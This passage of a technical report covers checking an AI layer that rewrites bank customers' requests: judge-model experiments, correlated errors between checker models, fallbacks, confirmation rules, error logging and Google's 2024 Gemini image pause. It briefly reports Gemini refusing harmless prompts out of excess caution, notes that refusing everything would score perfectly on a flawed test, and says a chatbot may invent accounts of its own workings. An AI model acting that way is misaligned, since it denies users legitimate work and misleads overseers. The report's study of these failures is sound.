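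| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

The denominators vary because 36 of the 960 judgments were missing. On topics where both versions had a usable judgment, the broader rewrite raised false approval by 23.3 points for GLM and 60.0 for DeepSeek, and the other two models fell in between. The checklist then lowered it by 24.0 to 76.0 points. The missing judgments could not have changed the direction of any of these effects.

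DeepSeek sometimes approved a passage even though its explanation mentioned the change. It rejected a passage in which "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" had become "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". When the surrounding text also changed, it approved the passage, and its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the same passage because of that shift. The error here came from the judge's standard for what counts as a difference, which is why a few lines of instructions could help so much.

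The experiment probably overstates how much the rewording alone caused the false approvals. One model wrote all the rewrites, and one annotator chose the test cases. A review of 24 rewrites found a possible additional change of meaning in 20. If the checklist led a judge to reject a passage because of one of these other changes, the rejection still counted as catching the planted change.

We also don't know how many good rewrites the checklist would reject. The only acceptable candidates in the test were passages with a changed heading, and GLM with the checklist rejected 8 of 77. A stricter judge isn't necessarily better. Suppose the bank's rewriter makes 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 messages, and a judge catches 90% of them but also rejects 5% of the correct rewrites. The judge would flag 900 bad rewrites and 4,950 good ones, so only about 15% of its warnings would be justified.

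The bank can still use the main finding, that a judge needs instructions on what to compare. The question "Do these two messages mean the same thing?" leaves the judge to decide whether the difference between a temporary and a permanent stop is minor. The bank's checklist could cover the action, the card, the amount, the date, any negation or condition, and whether the customer wants something done or only wants information. The bank should test the checklist on both correct rewrites and rewrites with planted errors, such as "freeze" changed to "cancel" in a long, otherwise faithful message.

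### A second rewriter

The bank can check a rewrite without a model as judge by giving the original message to a second model and comparing the two outputs. This works best with labels and structured commands, because ordinary code can compare them field by field. Two free-text rewrites will usually differ even when both are right, so the bank would again need a model to judge them.

If one model returns FREEZE_CARD for the message about the taxi and the other returns REPLACE_CARD, at least one is wrong or the message is ambiguous. The disagreement is a reason for the layer to abstain. A second model can catch occasional slips and errors peculiar to one model. It can also expose vague label descriptions if the two models interpret them differently.

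*What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a related feature, sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS), that uses several models to translate natural language into logical statements, which software can check against a company's rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, vague definitions of the terms in those rules can lead to the result TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS. Developers can then see the different interpretations the service found, so a bank would know what to ask the customer.

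Agreement between two models on a label is less informative than disagreement, because both may have misread the message in the same way.

### Why similar models miss the same errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

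P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the claim is "This customer wants to cancel the card", and the two models wrongly accept such claims 10% and 5% of the time. If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both are wrong in 10% × 5% = 0.5% of cases, so comparing their answers catches 90% of the better model's mistakes. If the weaker model makes every mistake that the better one makes, both are wrong in 5% of cases, and the comparison catches none.

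Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the written answers of different models. In this example, that gives:

0.005 + 0.25 × 0.300 × 0.218 ≈ 0.021

So 2.1% of the false claims would get past both models, about four times as many as if their errors were independent. Comparing the models would expose only 57% of the better one's mistakes. The real figure at a bank could be worse, because in these tests both models judged fixed claims separately, and errors may be more strongly related when one model judges text that another has written.

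Comparing two models' answers can reveal an error even when both are wrong, because with a list of 50 labels they may choose different wrong ones. However, they often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. With three wrong options, random guesses would match a third of the time, but two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but comparing them may miss a larger share of those mistakes.

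Choosing a checker from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the bank would learn more by testing particular pairs on its own messages than by choosing by developer. A more accurate checker from the same family may also be better than a less accurate one from another.

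Adding more models has the same limit, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges gave about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect fewer than one such item.

### Reverse translation and other consistency checks

A layer can also check a rewrite by converting it back. If a customer writes in Telugu and the layer translates the message into English, another model can translate it back into Telugu, and a judge can compare the result with the original. If the rewrite is a label or a command, the model writes out its meaning, such as "The customer wants to cancel the card permanently".

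Reconstructing the input from the rewrite and comparing it with the original catches lost or added information. If "freeze my card until Friday" becomes "freeze card", a model could not recover "until Friday" from the shorter text. But the comparison has to ignore details the form is meant to omit. The bank deliberately drops the taxi from FREEZE_CARD, so a judge that expected the taxi to reappear would reject a correct label.

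Reverse translation misses an error if translating back undoes it. Suppose a customer writes "block my card", meaning a temporary stop, and the rewriter changes this to "cancel my card". A model working backwards might turn "cancel" back into "block". The result matches the original exactly, so the comparison approves the rewrite and the main model receives an instruction to cancel the card. Using the same model in both directions makes this more likely, because it may treat the two words as interchangeable.

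Gorbett and colleagues found the same weakness in a simpler consistency check. They asked each model separately about two opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the error can be detected without knowing the right answer. But a model that accepts only the false statement is consistent, so the check misses its error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check detected between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. It could not distinguish the remaining shared errors from agreement on the right answer.

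The bank could call its checker twice, once to check whether the customer wants a temporary stop and once to check whether they want a permanent one. A yes to both would reveal a mistake, but a no to the first and a yes to the second would not, even if both answers were wrong because the card is in a taxi and the customer expects it back tomorrow.

Ordinary code can catch some mistakes that the models all miss, because it doesn't interpret the message. It can check that every amount, date and card number in the original also appears in the rewrite, and flag a rewrite that drops the word "not". If two models turn "£250" into "£25", comparing the digits still catches the mistake. But code can't determine whether "block" means freeze or cancel, and it will flag some correct rewrites, such as one that changes "two hundred and fifty pounds" to "£250".

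## Responding to doubtful and wrong rewrites

A check can flag a doubtful rewrite, but the customer is still waiting for a reply. Suppose somebody writes to the bank, "cards gone, can you sort it". The layer's best guess is FREEZE_CARD, but the score falls below the threshold, because the customer might also want a replacement or a permanent cancellation. The bank has five possible fallbacks:

| Fallback | Cost to the customer | Effect on the test evidence |
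|---|---|---|
| Pass the original message to the main model | No delay, but a higher risk of the wrong action | Tests on forms don't cover this path |
| Ask "What would you like me to do?" | Another message to write, while the card still works | The answer is new free text that the layer can misread |
| Offer buttons for the likely meanings | One tap, if the right option is there | Each button leads to a form that the bank has already tested |
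| Hand over to a member of staff | A wait, perhaps until morning | The bank has to check staff decisions separately |
| Refuse and give a phone number | Starting again elsewhere | No wrong action occurs, but the card stays active |

Passing the original input to the main model is the easiest option to build, but it sends the hardest requests down a path that the tests on forms didn't cover. The main model will probably struggle with many of them too.

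The earlier bound on the failure rate therefore needs another term. Let k be the coverage, and let f be the main model's failure rate on the messages that the layer declines. If r and m now describe only the requests that get a form:

P(failure) ≤ k × (r + m) + (1 − k) × f

Suppose coverage is 97% and r + m is 0.2%. Without the layer, the main model fails on 0.2% of all requests, so the team uses that figure for f, the failure rate on requests the layer declines, and gets a total of 0.20%. If f is really 5%, the total is 0.34%, about 70% higher. A random sample of 3,000 requests would include only about 90 that the layer declines, and even if the main model succeeded on all 90, the team could conclude only that f is probably below 3.3%.

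The bank should save the messages that the layer declines and test the complete product on them. It should also test ordinary messages with the layer switched off, because every request will bypass the layer if it crashes.

Asking the customer a clarifying question avoids guessing, but it takes time. A customer who left a card in a taxi may not look at their phone again for ten minutes. The bank can freeze the card before asking, since stopping payments is a sensible first step whether the customer wants a freeze, a replacement or a cancellation. Tests of the rewriting layer also have to include both the question and the customer's answer. A reply like "The second one" is meaningless without the question, so a test set of single messages won't show whether the layer interprets it correctly.

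Buttons avoid that problem because the software receives a fixed value. They also let the user choose among a model's guesses, which may work better than letting the model choose. *OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns operators' instructions for a spacecraft into structured commands. In one experiment, a small model produced several interpretations of each instruction and then picked one. With five interpretations instead of three, the list was more likely to include a correct one, but the model didn't pick a correct one any more often. The person who wrote the instruction might have recognized it. The bank's list still needs a "Something else" button, for the same reason that a router needs an OTHER label.

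Handing conversations to staff is expensive in general but may be affordable for a narrow class of requests. If the layer abstains on 3% of the bank's 50,000 freeze requests a year, staff get about four extra conversations a day. They should receive the original message so that the customer doesn't have to repeat it. Their decisions also give the bank correct labels for the messages the layer abstains on.

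Refusals can make an assistant look better in tests than it is. A test that counts only wrong actions gives a perfect score to an assistant that refuses everything. The bank should count a refused request to freeze a card as a failure unless the customer stops the card some other way.

### Designs that avoid silent guessing

An abstention threshold applies to the whole form, but often only one detail is missing. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, propose a protocol through which AI agents could operate laboratory instruments. It handles missing details one field at a time:

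1. The agent sends a goal in ordinary language, such as "scan this sample".
2. The instrument's software returns a proposed command, along with a question for each field it couldn't fill. For this goal, it asks for the start angle, the end angle and whether the steps should be fine or coarse.
3. If the software fills a gap itself, it lists the assumption. For a request for a "fine-step" scan, it notes that it took "fine" to mean steps of 0.01 degrees.
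4. The agent answers the questions or accepts the defaults, then confirms the proposal by its reference number.
5. The software checks the command against the instrument's limits and runs exactly the version that the agent confirmed.

The reference number prevents a second run of the model from replacing the confirmed command with a different one. If a bank customer approves "Freeze card 4417", the bank should likewise store that command and run it rather than send the conversation through the model again.

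Nobody has implemented the protocol yet, and Zhu and colleagues argue for its benefits without testing them. The agent that confirms an ordinary command is usually another AI model, which may share the misunderstanding. Zhu and colleagues present this step as a way to make commands reproducible and easy to inspect, and they rely on separate checks for safety.

A reply to the user can also cause trouble if software treats it as a command. *SmartIntent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a building-control system in which the model outputs a flag for requests that need clarification, a message for the user and a list of commands. Only the list can control the lights or the air conditioning, so a message such as "I could turn off all the lights" can't turn anything off. Ordinary code checks every device, action and value in the list before any command is carried out. When a request is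 ambiguous or names a device that doesn't exist, the model is supposed to set the flag and leave the list empty.

The message to a customer and the list of commands can disagree even when they are kept separate. For example, a bank's message might read "I've frozen your card" while the list of commands is empty, and the customer would stop worrying even though the card still works. The bank should write its confirmation only after the freeze function reports success.

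The flag also helps only if the model recognizes ambiguity. Wu and colleagues trained a small model on examples of the task, which raised its score for handling clarification by 22.8 percentage points. The devices were simulated, so the study doesn't show how people in a real building would respond to the questions.

Takubo and colleagues' spacecraft system leaves missing details for a later component to fill in. In one example, the operator tells the spacecraft to drift towards a target, spend one orbit near it and withdraw, all within five orbits. The language model records one orbit for the middle phase and leaves the other two durations empty. Planning software then chooses 2.5 and 1.5 orbits, which fit the limit, and it can't overwrite anything the operator specified. However, if the operator states no priorities or safety constraints, the system uses defaults instead of leaving those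 fields empty. These defaults are assumptions, and the operator can't correct them without seeing them.

The bank's record for the taxi message left the end date empty in the same way. If that customer had two cards, the card field should stay empty too, but no planning software could work out which card was missing, so the bank would have to ask the customer.

A model that leaves some fields empty can still fill others with wrong values. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026, produced exactly the right record for 98% of the commands in each of three sets of 100. A much smaller model got 75% right on one set. Its score rose to 88% when software flagged inconsistencies and let it revise the record up to twice, but allowing five revisions brought no further gain. Most of the remaining wrong records were valid, so the software had no inconsistencies to flag. All the commands came from templates,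 and real operators may be less predictable.

Later steps can also succeed when given the wrong command. When Takubo and colleagues replaced the language model with hand-written rules and used terse, radio-style commands, the system planned a feasible trajectory for 85 of the 100 commands, but only 60 of those trajectories matched what the operator had asked for.

### When to ask for confirmation

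Zhu and colleagues base the approval an action needs on how hazardous it is and how easily it can be reversed. An emergency stop is always available. Routine, reversible operations need no human approval. Operations that are costly or hard to reverse, or that use up an irreplaceable sample, need an operator's approval or a standing permission. Hazardous ones, such as firing a laser, need a safety authority's approval for that exact action, and the approval becomes invalid if any setting changes.

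The bank could apply the same idea:

| Action | Can the bank reverse it? | Harm if it is a mistake | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze a card | Yes, immediately | Payments fail until the customer lifts the freeze | Act, then offer to undo it |
| Unfreeze a card | Only until somebody uses the card | A thief may spend money | Ask first |
| Cancel a card | No | The customer waits days for a new one | Ask first |
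| Pay a new recipient | Often not | The customer may lose the money | Ask first and check the customer's identity |

Being able to reverse an action in the software isn't enough. After unfreezing a card, the bank can freeze it again a minute later, but that won't bring back money a thief has already spent.

A rough calculation helps with less obvious cases. Let q be the share of commands of this type that are wrong, d the share of wrong commands that customers notice and stop, H the average harm of a wrong command and K the cost of asking. Confirmation is worthwhile on average if:

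q × d × H > K

Suppose 1% of cancellation commands are wrong, each wrong one does £30 of harm, and customers stop 80% of them when asked to confirm. Confirmation then saves 0.01 × 0.8 × £30 = 24p per command. If reading and answering the question costs the customer the equivalent of 5p, the bank should ask. If a wrong card freeze does £1 of harm, confirmation at the same rates saves less than a penny and leaves a lost card active until the customer answers.

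The result depends heavily on d. If customers notice only 10% of wrong cancellations, confirmation saves 3p and costs 5p. Zhu and colleagues warn that people may approve requests without reading them and that frequent requests cause fatigue, but they don't measure how often either happens. They recommend asking for individual approval only when an action is hazardous and rare, and showing its settings and side effects in plain language.

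They also point out that a laboratory might label a hazardous operation as routine to avoid approvals, so they propose a minimum safety class for each type of operation. Similarly, the team that builds the bank's assistant shouldn't be able to remove the confirmation for cancellations just because customers complete more requests without it.

The wording of the question probably matters too, because customers can easily approve "Confirm CANCEL_CARD 4417?" without thinking. "Cancel this card permanently? You won't be able to use it again, even if you find it" gives the customer who left a card in a taxi a reason to stop. The summary should also include fields the layer left empty. A customer who wrote "Freeze my card once the hotel payment has gone through" can spot the mistake in "Freeze card 4417, starting now", but might miss it if the summary leaves out the start time.

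The bank can measure d by asking volunteers with test accounts to freeze a card, then showing some of them a summary that says the card will be cancelled. If 70 of 100 people shown the wrong summary stop, the true rate is probably between 60% and 80%. The rate among real customers may be lower, because a volunteer in a study is likely to read more carefully than somebody who has just lost a wallet. The test should also include people who have already approved a dozen correct summaries, since they may no longer be reading them.

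If a customer approves a wrong cancellation, the bank should still record it as an error by the rewriting layer. Otherwise, the recorded error rate will fall whenever customers check less carefully.

### Recording and tracing errors

Some mistakes will get past every check. To investigate them, the bank needs a single record of the original message, the form, the layer's version, the earlier conversation, the main model's version and the final action. Rerunning the layer can't replace this record, because a rewriter may produce different text the second time and the bank may have changed the label descriptions since the customer complained. Zhu and colleagues' protocol keeps a similar record with every measurement, including the exact settings, the instrument's software version and any approval.

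These records will contain card numbers and customers' private problems, so the bank should mask what it can, limit who reads them and delete them after a fixed period. It still needs to keep the original messages along with the forms, because a log of labels like FREEZE_CARD doesn't show what the customers wanted.

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant cancelled a card instead of freezing it. An engineer reads the original message, decides what the form should have been and gives the correct form to the same version of the main model:

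| Recorded form | Result with the correct form | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Good | The layer |
| Wrong | Bad | Both the layer and the main model |
| Correct | Bad | The main model |
| Correct | Good | Random variation, or something else in the main model's input |

The engineer should repeat the run many times, because one good result is weak evidence. The table also assumes that the bank's classes are right, so the engineer can't use it to tell when the cause is a class that is too broad.

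Once the engineer has found the cause, the bank can use the version number to find every other cancellation that the same version produced, read the original messages, and contact customers who were affected but never complained. The correction then needs the retesting described earlier.

Complaints reveal only the mistakes that customers notice, so staff also need to read a sample of ordinary requests. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 requests in a month and flags 2,000 of them because the layer's score was low or the customer immediately rephrased the request. Staff read 200 of the flagged requests and find 40 errors, which suggests about 400 errors among all 2,000. They also read 1,000 of the other 98,000 and find 2 errors, which suggests about 200 more. A team that read only flagged requests would miss a third of the estimated total. The second estimate is very uncertain because it rests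 on only two errors, and the 98,000 requests could plausibly contain anywhere from about 25 to 700. Reviewers should choose a label before they see the layer's choice, so that a plausible wrong label doesn't influence them.

### Letting users see and undo a rewrite

Customers can correct some mistakes themselves if they can see how the layer interpreted their request. OpenAI's revised_prompt field gives developers the rewritten text, but users see it only if the developer displays it. After freezing a card, the bank could write "I've frozen the card ending in 4417" and add two buttons, "Unfreeze" and "That's not what I asked for". It doesn't need to show a label or a technical record.

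The separate buttons make the log more useful. Many people unfreeze a card because they have found it, so unfreezing alone doesn't show whether the layer was right. Customers use the other button to report a misunderstanding, and the bank can add those messages to its review.

If the layer rewrote a question before searching the help pages, the assistant could show the rewritten question and offer to search again with the customer's own words. That second search has to skip the rewriter, which might otherwise make the same mistake again.

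Undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. The customer can lift a mistaken freeze in seconds, but the hotel may already have given the room to somebody else after the payment failed.

### Google's images of people

On 22 February 2024, Google stopped its chatbot, Gemini, from generating images of people after users had publicly shared its mistakes. It had added image generation to Gemini three weeks earlier. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes a widely shared post in which a request for a portrait of an American Founding Father produced a Native American man, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with darker skin, all in colonial-era clothes.

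Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account a day later in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests that clearly shouldn't get a range, such as those about particular historical settings. Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts it treated as sensitive.

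The error with historical settings resembles over-merging, but that doesn't show that a rewriter caused it. Raghavan refers only to "tuning" and never mentions changes to users' prompts. AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* called the explanation partial.

Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* states as fact that Gemini was rewriting prompts to make the images more diverse, but gives no evidence for this. A press report in the AI Incident Database says only that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" before the prompt reaches the image model. The report relies partly on a user who claimed to have persuaded Gemini to explain how it worked. A chatbot's description of its own workings is weak evidence, because the chatbot may make it up.

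Rewriting is a plausible cause, but Google's account doesn't confirm it. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, told the Post that Google might have added terms to prompts, or might have generated extra images and moved those with darker-skinned people to the top. Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions. Google Cloud documented a rewriter for developers, but it was part of a separate product, so it doesn't show whether Google rewrote prompts in this case.

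Google's engineers could have quickly told Mitchell's two explanations apart if they had records of the prompt the image model received and all the images it generated. If the model received "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous" after a user typed "portrait of a chef", something had changed the prompt. If the prompt was unchanged but the displayed images differed from the full set the model generated, the ranking was responsible. People outside the company could see only the original prompt and the final pictures.

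Google in effect refused a whole category of requests, including some that had been working. Before the shutdown, a Post reporter asked for an engineer, a teacher and several other kinds of people, and Gemini included White people in the results. The newspaper couldn't determine how widespread the problem was, and viral posts are a poor guide because people share the strangest results. A complete stop is still reasonable when a company doesn't yet know which requests will fail and users can manage without the feature.

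Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. In August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that images of people would return over the following days, starting with paying users in English. Google said it had improved its test sets and had people deliberately try to make the feature fail. It had also switched to a newer image model, Imagen 3, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

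A bank couldn't suspend card freezes for six months while it investigated. It needs a narrower response ready in advance, such as reverting to the previous version of the rewriting layer, or having staff approve every cancellation while freezes continue.
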